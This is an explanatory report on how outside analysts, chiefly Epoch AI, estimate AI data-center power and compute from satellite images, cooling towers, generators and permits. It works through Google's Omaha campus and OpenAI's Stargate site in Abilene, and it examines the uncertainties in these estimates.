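# Estimating data-center compute capacity from satellite imagery and power infrastructure

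## What can be seen from above and how it becomes an estimate of compute

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, full of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Owners rarely publish a site's "compute", which is the number of calculations per second its AI chips can perform, so a small number of outside analysts estimate it from satellite photographs, building permits, company statements and chip sales figures.

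Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs the largest open effort. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a free database of 13 large American sites in November 2025. The database covered 99 sites a year later, and the terms in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) let anyone download and reuse the data with credit. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, sells similar work to cloud companies, chip vendors and investors. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* follows more than 5,000 data centers of all kinds and uses software to detect construction in satellite images, but outsiders cannot check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* works through two cases in public, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee. Its author also contributed to Epoch AI's database, so agreement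 between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Why the figures are missing

Secrecy usually begins before construction, when developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Virginia sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found that at least 25 of the 31 data center projects they surveyed in the state had used them, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, every member of the board that negotiated one project signed agreements under code names such as "Project Lightning". The board approved the deal in April 2026, and the state announced it in May. The campus will draw 300 megawatts (MW) in its first phase.

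The developer's chief executive gave securities law as the main reason for secrecy. A planned campus counts as inside information about a listed company, and officials may not know the trading rules that apply. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) describes the commercial motive. A developer that negotiates in confidence, or through a shell company, can get land and subsidies on better terms and make locations compete with each other. Microsoft has announced that it will stop signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments, which Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* calls a first among major tech firms. Pennsylvania's governor banned them in August 2026 for the agencies he oversees.

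Official statistics do not yet fill the gap. The US Energy Information Administration began a voluntary pilot survey in March, for which it had identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). A month later, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced that a mandatory survey would follow (*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026). The European Union already collects energy and water figures from individual data centers but keeps each site's figures confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, trace the confidentiality clause to lobbying by Microsoft and an industry association. The European Commission denies copying the lobbyists' text (The Star, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*, 2026).

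When a company announces a number, it usually describes the finished campus, while the buildings come online in stages over months or years. A figure in megawatts (MW) is also ambiguous, because it can refer to IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling, power conversion and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE, which is more useful for sizing a site, is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It is slightly higher than PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, an announced "100 MW" could mean 100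 MW of IT power or about 77 MW.

### Why the heat gives a site away

Chips turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, and AI chips use a lot of it in a small space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of an Nvidia cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 chips. The processors in it use over 100 kilowatts, while a cabinet in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. Large fans and air conditioning can cool the ordinary cabinet, but in an AI data center a liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up the heat and passes it to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms.

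From there, the heat commonly leaves through a cooling tower or an air-cooled chiller. A cooling tower, a unit with one or a few large fans, exposes warm water to the outside air and removes heat by evaporating some of the water. An air-cooled chiller, a boxy unit with many small fans, blows air over a coil of refrigerant and evaporates no water. Because towers release vapour and chillers release hot air, both have to stand in the open, beside the building or on its roof. The method works because the amount of cooling equipment outside grows with the amount of electricity the computers inside can use. There are exceptions, including Amazon's standard buildings, but Epoch AI thinks it is substantially harder to hide an AI project of this scale than it was to hide the Manhattan Project.

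### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, the main hall of a data center can look like a warehouse, since both are very large buildings with flat, often white roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a combination of three features to tell them apart.

The cooling equipment is the most informative visible feature. Chillers look like rows of rectangular units with a grid of small fans on top, and cooling towers look like blocks with a line of much larger round openings. At sites with cooling towers, the chillers that feed them are generally indoors, so they cannot be seen from above.

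Backup generators, usually diesel, look like thin pale boxes in regular rows along the walls of the hall. Unlike chillers, they have no visible fans. The plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them. Because diesel engines pollute, American operators normally need an air quality permit that lists the number and capacity of the generators. Analysts can compare these figures with the images, but only as a check on the other evidence, because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak power.

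The third feature is the substation, which steps grid voltage down for the site. In the United States it is an open grey lot with steel frames, cables and block-shaped transformers. In China, and in hot, dry countries such as the UAE, a plain building often covers it, leaving only the cables visible.

A factory may also have a substation, and the one in the picture may belong to an unrelated plant next door. A big hall with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists treats all these signs as guidelines because layouts differ between companies and countries.

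### The images and what they cost

Ground resolution, the width of ground covered by one pixel, determines what an analyst can do with an image. Free images come mostly from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites. According to the US Geological Survey, their sharpest bands have a resolution of 10 m and they cover all land every five days. Clouds obscure the ground on many passes, and eoPortal lists the design goal as one cloud-free image every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa. That is enough to tell when land was cleared and roofs were closed, and so to follow a site's construction month by month.

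Sentinel-2 images are too coarse for counting fans. One pixel covers 100 square metres, an area that a commercial image at 30 cm divides into about 1,100 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists put the threshold for recognising the main features at 50 cm, while the small fans on air-cooled chillers need 30 cm or better. Two companies supply most of the images used in this work. Vantor, formerly Maxar, advertises ten satellites that can return to the same place 15 times a day. Airbus advertises a daily pass anywhere with its two Pléiades Neo satellites, which have a native resolution of 30 cm. These figures describe how often a satellite could pass over a site, but a usable picture also depends on the weather and can take a long time to get in cloudy regions.

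Analysts usually buy images through resellers. Epoch AI mostly uses SkyWatch, which charges about the same per square kilometre as its competitors SkyFi and LandInfo (SkyWatch, *Pricing*; SkyFi, *Pricing*, 2025; LandInfo price list, 2026). The resellers differ much more in the smallest area a customer may order. The last column below gives the price of that smallest order, calculated by multiplying the area by the price per square kilometre.

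| Reseller and resolution | Existing image, per km² | New image, per km² | Smallest new order | Cheapest new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyWatch, 30–49 cm | from $19 | from $29 | 1 km² | $29 |
| SkyFi, 16–30 cm | $22.50–35 | $30 | 25 km² | $750 |
| LandInfo, Vantor satellites, 30 cm | $25.50 | $32.50 | 50 km² | $1,625 |
| LandInfo, Airbus Pléiades Neo, 30 cm | $22.50 | $32.50 | 100 km² | $3,250 |

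OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 km², so a new satellite image of it would cost around $100 at SkyWatch's starting price. LandInfo charges 80 percent more for new 30 cm Vantor images of some high-demand areas. Almost any research group can afford one image, but frequent images of a hundred sites are expensive. This is one reason analysts use free satellite images to establish dates and buy sharp ones only when there is equipment to count. Epoch AI supplements satellite images with photographs from aircraft and sometimes with video and thermal images from drones.

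### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's estimate for a site runs through six links, and the share of assumption grows along the way.

Analysts first have to find the site, and the lead nearly always comes from text, such as a company announcement, a news story or someone else's database. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched the county in Google Earth, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. In a case like this, analysts observe the location directly but infer the owner from the look of the buildings. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that data centers can be identified from images alone. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database hold a little under half of the world's AI compute.

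Next the analyst identifies the cooling equipment and counts the units and the fans on each. The counts are also observations, as reliable as the image, but the type of unit is a judgement. Misidentifying it makes every later number wrong, because a cooling tower and a chiller of similar size remove very different amounts of heat.

Cooling capacity comes third. Epoch AI's cooling model predicts a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It is a statistical model fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products, and it assumes that installed equipment performs as specified. Photographs don't show fan speed, and the specifications suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the unit.

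To get IT power, Epoch AI divides the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat that does not come from computers, such as losses in power supplies. This step uses no new observations. Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 100 MW, the true value is most likely between 71 and 140 MW. It then multiplies IT power by peak PUE to get total facility power. Unless it has better evidence, it uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large numbers of data centers, and 1.4 for everyone else.

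Nothing visible from above shows the type of chip, which is the fifth link. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, partly for this reason. The Federation of American Scientists defends the images as a check on construction and a rough guide to capacity, but concedes the point about chips. For some sites, the owner has disclosed the hardware. For the rest, Epoch AI looks up which chips the owner was buying and assumes that they go into service one quarter after the sale. It assigns Nvidia's B200 to a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips to a Google site from early 2026. This reasoning could be circular, because some of the ownership figures, such as xAI's, were themselves worked out from data centers.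 Epoch AI says it uses only the independent part of those figures.

Compute estimates depend heavily on chip type, as Epoch AI's figures show. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses the company's own Trainium chips, has about 1,037 MW of IT power, while Stargate Abilene has 824 MW. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has a quarter more compute, because each megawatt there supports over 50% more compute.

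Once a chip type is chosen, Epoch AI's chip model divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network around it, to get the number of chips. Because chips differ in speed, the estimate then uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that most work cannot use. As far as Epoch AI knows, companies train most of their leading models in 8-bit format. A site's H100e is its number of chips times the peak 8-bit speed of each, divided by the H100's speed.

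These estimates assume that the operator has filled the halls with as many chips as the cooling and power allow. They also describe peak speed, not actual use. The sites in the database draw on average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, because machines are idle or under maintenance part of the time.

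## How cooling towers were turned into megawatts at Google's Omaha campus

Epoch AI's figures for Google's campus in northwest Omaha are based on a count of cooling towers. Nebraska's environmental regulator has published a water flow rate for the same towers, which provides a rare chance to check an estimate of IT power made from photographs of cooling equipment. The towers' permit is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, which 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha* identifies as Google's representative in a request to the city to rezone 187 acres next to the original site of about 270 acres.

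### Why cooling capacity limits IT power

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a hall with 80 MW of computers at full load gives off 80 MW of heat. If the cooling equipment can remove only 60 MW, the hall warms up until the operator turns machines down or they shut themselves off. Cooling capacity is therefore an upper limit on IT power, but actual IT power may be lower because an operator can install more cooling than the computers need or leave part of the hall empty.

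Equipment other than the computers also produces heat. According to a SemiAnalysis rule of thumb, 60 to 80 percent of the power that doesn't reach the computers goes to the cooling system, 15 to 30 percent to the electrical system, mostly as losses, and 5 to 20 percent to lighting and everything else.

### How the cooling model works

Epoch AI's cooling model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area and fans, using regression formulas fitted to the capacities in manufacturers' specifications. The formula for air-cooled chillers starts from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula because evaporation lets a tower remove far more heat than a chiller of the same size.

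Such formulas should work because both kinds of unit get rid of heat by moving outside air, and more or larger fans move more air. But airflow also depends on fan speed, and a tower removes more heat when the air is dry or the water enters hotter. A manufacturer can therefore quote quite different capacities for the same unit, which is why the estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

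Epoch AI points to similar work on cities. *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* (2023) used image-recognition software to find the equipment through which chillers release their heat, and then estimated its capacity. It estimated 18.6 MW of cooling in one city center, less than a fifth of the cooling capacity of one Google building. The software detected 87 percent of the equipment, and 77 percent of its detections were correct. Finding small units among rooftop clutter is difficult, but at Omaha each building has seven large towers that a person can count. The harder part at a data center is estimating the capacity of each unit, and the detection percentages don't measure how accurately the study did that.

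### From towers to IT power

Epoch AI uses two formulas once it has a capacity for each unit:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling overhead is the allowance for heat that does not come from the computers.

The published example is a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. Epoch AI reports a model output of 210.5 MW of cooling and compares it with a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute in a state permit document. By industry convention, one "cooling tower ton" is 15,000 BTU of heat an hour, or 4,396 watts, and corresponds to a flow of 3 gallons a minute. The flow in the permit document therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, and the model's figure is 0.6 percent lower.

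The air quality permit lists the cooling towers' water flow because regulators needed it to calculate particulate emissions. Towers lose a little water as fine droplets, and when the droplets dry, the minerals in them become airborne particles. According to the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), the towers could emit 5.07 tons of particulate matter a year, out of 7.49 tons for the whole site. Because the flow was listed for this calculation, it is a good independent check on estimates of computing power.

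However, Epoch AI's caption gives 210.5 MW for the seven towers of one building, while the fact sheet's 144,480 gallons a minute is the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells (a cell is one fan and the section of tower under it), and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons a minute. Seven towers would therefore circulate 72,240 gallons a minute, which converts to about 106 MW. If the model did estimate 210.5 MW for seven towers, the estimate was about double the correct figure and matched only because it was compared with the flow for two buildings.

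More probably, the image shows one building and its caption gives the total cooling capacity for both, 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), the database entry for the site, assigns 79 MW of IT power to each building. That does not fit 210 MW of cooling per building, but it is reasonable for 105 MW.

The backup generators also suggest that each building has about 79 MW of IT power. The fact sheet lists 81 main generators for the two buildings, with a combined maximum fuel intake of about 2,016 million BTU an hour, or 591 MW of fuel energy. Large diesel generators turn roughly 35 to 40 percent of that into electricity, so the set could supply 207 to 236 MW. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE for Google, two buildings with 79 MW of IT power each need about 190 MW in total, which leaves some generators to spare. With twice the IT power, they would need about 380 MW, more than the generators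 could supply. But some large AI sites install far less backup than they would need to run fully, so the generators alone are not conclusive.

With the caption corrected, the Omaha calculation looks like this:

| | One building, 7 towers | Two buildings, 14 towers |
|---|---|---|
| Water flow in the permit document | 72,240 gallons a minute | 144,480 gallons a minute |
| The same flow converted to heat | 106 MW | 212 MW |
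| Epoch AI's cooling model | 105 MW | 210.5 MW |
| Epoch AI's IT power | 79 MW | 158 MW |
| Total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 95 MW | 190 MW |

The permit figure is also an estimate of heat, based on an assumed temperature drop. The heat a tower removes depends on the water's flow and on how much the water cools on its way through, and the fact sheet gives the flow but no temperatures. Three gallons a minute carry 15,000 BTU an hour only if the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C). If Google designed the towers for a drop of 15°F, the same flow would carry 50% more heat, about 318 MW. The match therefore shows that the model agrees with the towers' nominal rating under a standard assumption, and the real capacity could differ from both.

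### The size of the cooling overhead

Epoch AI's methodology gives no value for cooling overhead, but the Omaha figures imply 1.33 (210.5 MW divided by 158 MW). That is above the expected range of 1 to 1.2 for a Google site with a peak PUE of 1.2, since Epoch AI places cooling capacity between IT power and total facility power.

The definition of the unit may explain the difference. A cooling tower ton is 15,000 BTU an hour, while a ton of refrigeration is 12,000. The extra 3,000 account for the heat that a chiller's compressor adds on the way to the tower. If Google's towers serve chillers, 210.5 MW at the towers corresponds to 168 MW of heat from inside the buildings, and the remaining overhead is 1.07. SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb gives nearly the same overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, each watt of IT power comes with 0.2 watts of other consumption. Equipment other than cooling uses 20 to 40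 percent of that, which adds 0.04 to 0.08 watts of heat inside the building, for an overhead of 1.04 to 1.08.

This is a reconstruction, and spare equipment would also explain much of the gap. If one tower in each building is a spare, the overhead for the other six is 1.14, which is within the expected range. The choice of overhead matters about as much as the model's own error. Applying an overhead of 1.07 directly to the 210.5 MW would give the two buildings 197 MW of IT power, a quarter more than Epoch AI's figure.

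### Where the default peak PUE values come from

Peak PUE is multiplied in last, so an error in it affects total facility power but not IT power. Epoch AI bases its defaults, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, on several published averages, then allows for a slightly higher ratio on hot days. Uptime Institute reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW and above, and SemiAnalysis has used 1.35 for a typical rented facility. Google reported an average of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025.

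The default peak PUE of 1.2 may be somewhat high for Omaha. Air cooling tends to need a higher peak PUE than evaporative cooling, and Epoch AI notes elsewhere that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. Omaha has evaporative towers, and Google's average PUE is low. If the campus's true peak PUE were 1.15, the two buildings would need 182 MW in total instead of 190 MW, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the cooling model.

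The default of 1.4 for other operators is less reliable. The 2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report, which Epoch AI used for an earlier dataset, put the average PUE of specialised AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, against 1.43 for all American data centers. A new AI site run by a smaller company may resemble the specialised facilities more than the national average. The default also directly affects the estimated number of chips when an analyst works backwards from total facility power. If a company announces 100 MW of total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 71 MW of IT power, while a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 83 MW.

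### Five buildings, three of them standing

Epoch AI applies the 79 MW to each building in turn, and dates each one from satellite images. The later rows are projections.

| Building | When it starts operating | IT power, running total | Compute, running total | Compute the building adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 158 MW | 88,000 H100e | 48,000 H100e |
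| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 316 MW | 503,000 H100e | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 395 MW | 904,000 H100e | 401,000 H100e |

Epoch AI inferred when the buildings became operational from visible construction progress, without seeing any computers switched on. Builders began clearing land in November 2021. Epoch AI counted Building 1 as operational in April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it had looked finished for five. Building 2 had three cooling towers in July 2024. By November its roof had been on for eight months and workers were just finishing the towers, so Epoch AI counted it as operational from that month. An image from March 2025 showed no obvious construction around Building 2, but Epoch AI did not say it was confident about the building until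 April, five months after the date it assigned.

Vapour from evaporative cooling is sometimes a more direct sign that a building is running. At another Google campus, which also has seven towers and 79 MW per building, Epoch AI concluded that two buildings were running because vapour was rising from their towers. Both observations date from winter, when cold air makes the vapour easier to see. Google's water reports are weaker evidence. According to the Flatwater Free Press, a Nebraska news outlet, the company reported consuming 134.7 million gallons in the state in 2023 and about 732.1 million in 2025, a period in which Omaha's first two buildings opened. These figures cover all of Google's Nebraska sites, so they do not isolate Omaha's consumption.

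The capacity estimate for Building 3 is less certain than those for the first two. In October 2025 the building had all its backup generators, though workers were still installing them, and two of its towers had fans. By mid-May 2026 it was almost complete, but its towers were unusually spaced, and Epoch AI saw no obvious sign that Google would add more before opening. Epoch AI still gave the building the same 79 MW and assumed that it opened by the end of June. The true figure is different if Google changed the number or type of towers.

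The site for Buildings 4 and 5 is cleared land, and Epoch AI expects two buildings because the site has room for two. It assumed that Building 4's foundations would start at the end of May 2026 and that construction would take a year and eight months, as it did for Building 3. It assumed that Building 5 would follow six months after Building 4.

A newer permit suggests that Epoch AI's projection may be too low. Permits are the only documents used here that cover construction satellites can't yet see. *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, opened a public comment period in July 2026 on an expansion with 24 more two-cell cooling towers and 76 more main backup generators. At seven towers and 79 MW per building, 24 towers would serve about 271 MW of IT power. Epoch AI projects 158 MW for Buildings 4 and 5, or 237 MW if the towers for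 Building 3 are among the 24. The notice names no buildings and gives no tower sizes, so Google may be planning smaller towers, hotter chips or a building that isn't in the projection. Companies also change their plans after getting a permit.

The compute column depends much less on the cooling model than it seems to. All five buildings have the same IT power, but the fifth has ten times the compute of the first, entirely because of Epoch AI's assumptions about which generation of Google's own chips will go into each building. These assumptions vary even for buildings already standing. The satellite viewer for Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* has shown 108,000 H100e for the first two buildings, while the database entry lists 88,000, though both sources give 158 MW of IT power.

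### How much the accuracy figures prove

Epoch AI tested the cooling model against true cooling capacities in two cases and calls its estimates there near-perfect. In other cases it used a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that value. The largest error was an underestimate by a factor of 1.3, well within the factor of two that the specifications allow. Epoch AI's methodology links to a spreadsheet with the error calculations.

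According to a footnote, the largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. The reported errors are therefore at least partly in-sample, which makes them considerably weaker evidence of the model's accuracy. Models generally do better on the cases used to tune them than on new ones, especially when there are few such cases. With only two known cooling capacities, a single adjustment could move both estimates close to the true values.

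The Omaha match is suspiciously good for the same reason. Epoch AI gives a margin of a factor of 1.4 for 80 percent of its IT power estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate would fall within 1 percent of the truth only about one time in 30. The two near-perfect results could be luck, the tuning may have used those sites, or cooling capacity may be easier to predict than IT power, which also depends on the uncertain overhead. Epoch AI's description is consistent with all three explanations.

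The 77 to 118 percent range is an imperfect measure of the cooling model's accuracy because reference values based on chip numbers are themselves estimates. They come from Epoch AI's chip model, which assumes that networking and other equipment add 14 percent to the servers' power. Errors in these values may explain some of the disagreement, in which case the cooling model is more accurate than the range suggests. But where a reference value and the cooling model are wrong in the same direction, the comparison hides the error.

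Epoch AI's stated factor of 1.4 allows for more error than the worst case in its reference set, which is the right way to treat in-sample errors. Epoch AI attributes the figure to "additional analysis" but does not describe that analysis in the methodology. Taken at face value, the factor means that the IT power of the two older Omaha buildings is most likely between 113 and 221 MW, although the permit makes much of that range improbable. It also means that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. The margin can hardly cover sites where analysts mistake the type of cooling or cannot see it, as happened with Microsoft and Amazon buildings.

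These errors won't necessarily cancel out across many sites, because companies reuse their designs. Epoch AI estimates 79 MW per building at two Google campuses. If the true figure for that design were 95 MW, Epoch AI would underestimate every building of that type by 16 MW.

A cleaner test would use sites whose true capacity Epoch AI learned only after it had settled on its formulas. Building 3 in Omaha could provide such a test. The draft operating permit covers only equipment that Google has already installed in Buildings 1 and 2, so Building 3's towers will need a separate permit or a revision. When the regulator releases the towers' water flow, anyone can compare it with the 79 MW that Epoch AI has already published for the building.

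## Six estimates compared at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene

The check on Epoch AI's Omaha estimate was a single number in a permit. Many more figures are available for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, because its developer, its tenant and the state's environmental regulator have all published some. Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build AI data centers, and Abilene was its first site. Crusoe, the developer, is building eight halls there. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

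Epoch AI compared six estimates of one building's total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. It doesn't list the six in its methodology, but says some come from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling model and the chip model. It also cites the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines as the evidence visible from above. Public documents contain enough figures to rebuild much of the comparison and see why the chosen value is near the bottom of the range.

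### What Crusoe disclosed

In March 2025, Crusoe announced a second phase that would bring the campus to eight buildings, about 4 million square feet and 1.2 GW (insideHPC, *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW*, 2025). The first two buildings had 980,000 square feet and "200+ megawatts". Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* gives a more exact figure of 206 MW for the capacity coming online in 2025.

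These figures conflict if they describe the same kind of power. Two of the buildings would have 103 MW each and the other six 166 MW each, although all eight are about the same size. The figures are consistent if the 206 MW is IT power and the 1.2 GW is total facility power. Crusoe (2026) still mixes the two in its announcement of a neighbouring campus for Microsoft, which describes the first phase of the Stargate site as "two 100 MW buildings" and, in the next sentence, gives 1.2 GW for all eight.

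The number of chips caused more confusion. CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas* reported an early plan for up to 100,000 chips in each building. By March 2025, Crusoe's figure was up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building. Strictly, a GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 B200 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so 50,000 of them would contain 3.6 million chips. A GB200 without the suffix is a module with two B200 chips, which would make 100,000 chips per building. heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* used that reading and estimated 800,000 chips for the campus. Epoch AI reads the phrase as 50,000 individual chips, because in its experience that is what people in the industry usually mean.

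### The chip model in both directions

Power consumption can show which reading is right. When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI's chip model gives IT power directly:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip is the power of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking. The factor of 1.14, which Epoch AI calls IT overhead, covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI based it on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72, and applies it to every type of chip.

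Nvidia rates each B200 in these cabinets at up to 1.2 kW. Adding the chip's share of the server's power raises that to about 1.83 kW, and adding IT overhead raises it to about 2.09 kW. At that rate, 50,000 chips need 104 MW of IT power, 100,000 need 209 MW, and 3.6 million need 7.5 GW. The 800,000 chips in heise's article would need almost 1.7 GW before cooling, but the same article gives 1.2 GW for the whole campus. Of these chip counts, only 50,000 fits the power that Crusoe announced.

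In the other direction, the formula starts from IT power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead is the power of a server divided by the power of its AI chips alone. For the GB200 NVL72 it is about 1.53, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives 1.74. Epoch AI also uses the combined factor for servers without Nvidia chips, so when it estimates chip numbers at Google and Amazon sites, it assumes that those companies' servers have about the same overheads as Nvidia's.

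Dividing Epoch AI's 147 MW by 1.4, the default peak PUE for operators other than hyperscalers, gives 105 MW of IT power. At 2.09 kW per chip, that is about 50,000 chips, which matches Crusoe's figure. The match is a weak check because Epoch AI trusts its chip model more than its cooling model, and the chip model gives 146 MW of total facility power for 50,000 chips. If Epoch AI chose 147 MW mainly for that reason, the calculation only recovers the chip count it started from. Crusoe's 206 MW is a better test because Crusoe stated it as a power figure. It equals 103 MW per building, or about 49,000 chips, which is within 2 percent of the 50,000 that Crusoe disclosed.

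The last step converts chips to compute. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the database entry for the site, lists the campus at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second. That is about 5.05 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 400,000 chips, or 2.55 times the speed of an H100. Each building therefore has about 127,000 H100e, and the campus has about 1,019,000.

This last step doesn't use power when the number of chips is known. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) first listed 421 MW of IT power for the first four buildings, or 105 MW each, and now lists 412 MW, or 103 MW each, which is Crusoe's figure. Its compute estimate for those buildings is 509,000 H100e in both versions. At most sites no one has disclosed the hardware, so an error in IT power carries over in full to the compute estimate.

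For those sites, Epoch AI guesses the type of chip from what the owner was buying one quarter before the site opened. At Abilene the relevant purchases would be Oracle's, since Crusoe owns only the buildings. A wrong guess would cause a large error in the compute estimate. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server uses up to 10.2 kW, or 1.45 kW per chip including IT overhead, so a 103 MW building could hold about 71,000 H100s. It would then have little more than half the compute it would have if filled with B200s.

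Abilene provides little evidence on whether one quarter is the right lag. Oracle started delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI dates the first full building to late September, but it chose that date partly because it thought three months was long enough to install 50,000 chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the campus now has both B200s and newer B300s, although it gives all eight buildings the same IT power and compute. Nvidia rates the B300 at up to 1.4 kW. With the same overheads, 103 MW would support about 42,000 B300s, so the compute of the later buildings is less certain than that of the first.

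### What the permits add

Permits can list equipment, with model numbers, a year before it appears in photographs. In January 2025, Abilene DC I, LLC sent the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality an application for the "Longhorn Data Center". The commission's file (TCEQ, 2025) lists each generator and turbine separately. There are 18 diesel emergency generators (six of 3 MW, nine of 2 MW and three of 2.5 MW) and ten gas turbines of two models. Later applications for the same site came from Crusoe Energy Systems LLC and the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association. None of these names would lead a reader to OpenAI, but the applications can be linked by the registration number that the state gives each site.

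Air permit applications can also include drawings and the number of planned buildings. In one application, Epoch AI found blueprints of the first two Abilene buildings on page 157. Building filings give sizes and dates. One filed with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes fitting out a data hall in a finished shell of 484,960 square feet. The owner is "Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC" of Denver, where Crusoe has its headquarters. The owner's name and the shell's size match the six later buildings at Abilene. Epoch AI used the expected completion date in a similar filing to decide when Building 2 opened. At another Crusoe site, it used a tax abatement agreement, in which a local government reduces a developer's taxes and records what the developer intends to build.

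All of these documents describe plans, and the plans for Abilene kept changing. An analyst who read only the first application would have missed the changes in two later permits. One, described in TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, would let five of the turbines, rated at 34.1 MW each, burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year. The other, described in TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary*, covers additional generating equipment to supply the data center buildings. That summary lists the expected pollution, including 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but not the equipment's capacity in megawatts. Both summaries include a warning that the details may change during the review and that the summary doesn't bind the applicant.

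### Why backup generators no longer measure a site

Adding up the capacity of the backup generators in an air permit used to be a convenient way to estimate a data center's peak power. Owners who can't tolerate an interruption buy enough generators to run the whole site, including the cooling, at full load, plus some spares. For these sites, the generator capacity in the permit slightly overestimates total facility power.

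The rule badly underestimates capacity at Abilene. The 18 diesel generators have a combined capacity of 43.5 MW. Epoch AI describes the air permit application it used as covering Buildings 1 and 2, and Crusoe filed that application before it announced the second phase. The rule would therefore give each building 22 MW, about a seventh of the true figure.

Gas turbines have largely replaced diesel generators for backup power at the site. In its 2024 report, Crusoe described a 350 MW gas plant there that would let it use gas instead of diesel for long-term backup. The plant could power the first two buildings, which Epoch AI estimates need about 294 MW, but it could supply less than a third of what all eight need. *Stargate Abilene*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, puts the plant's capacity at 360 MW based on permits.

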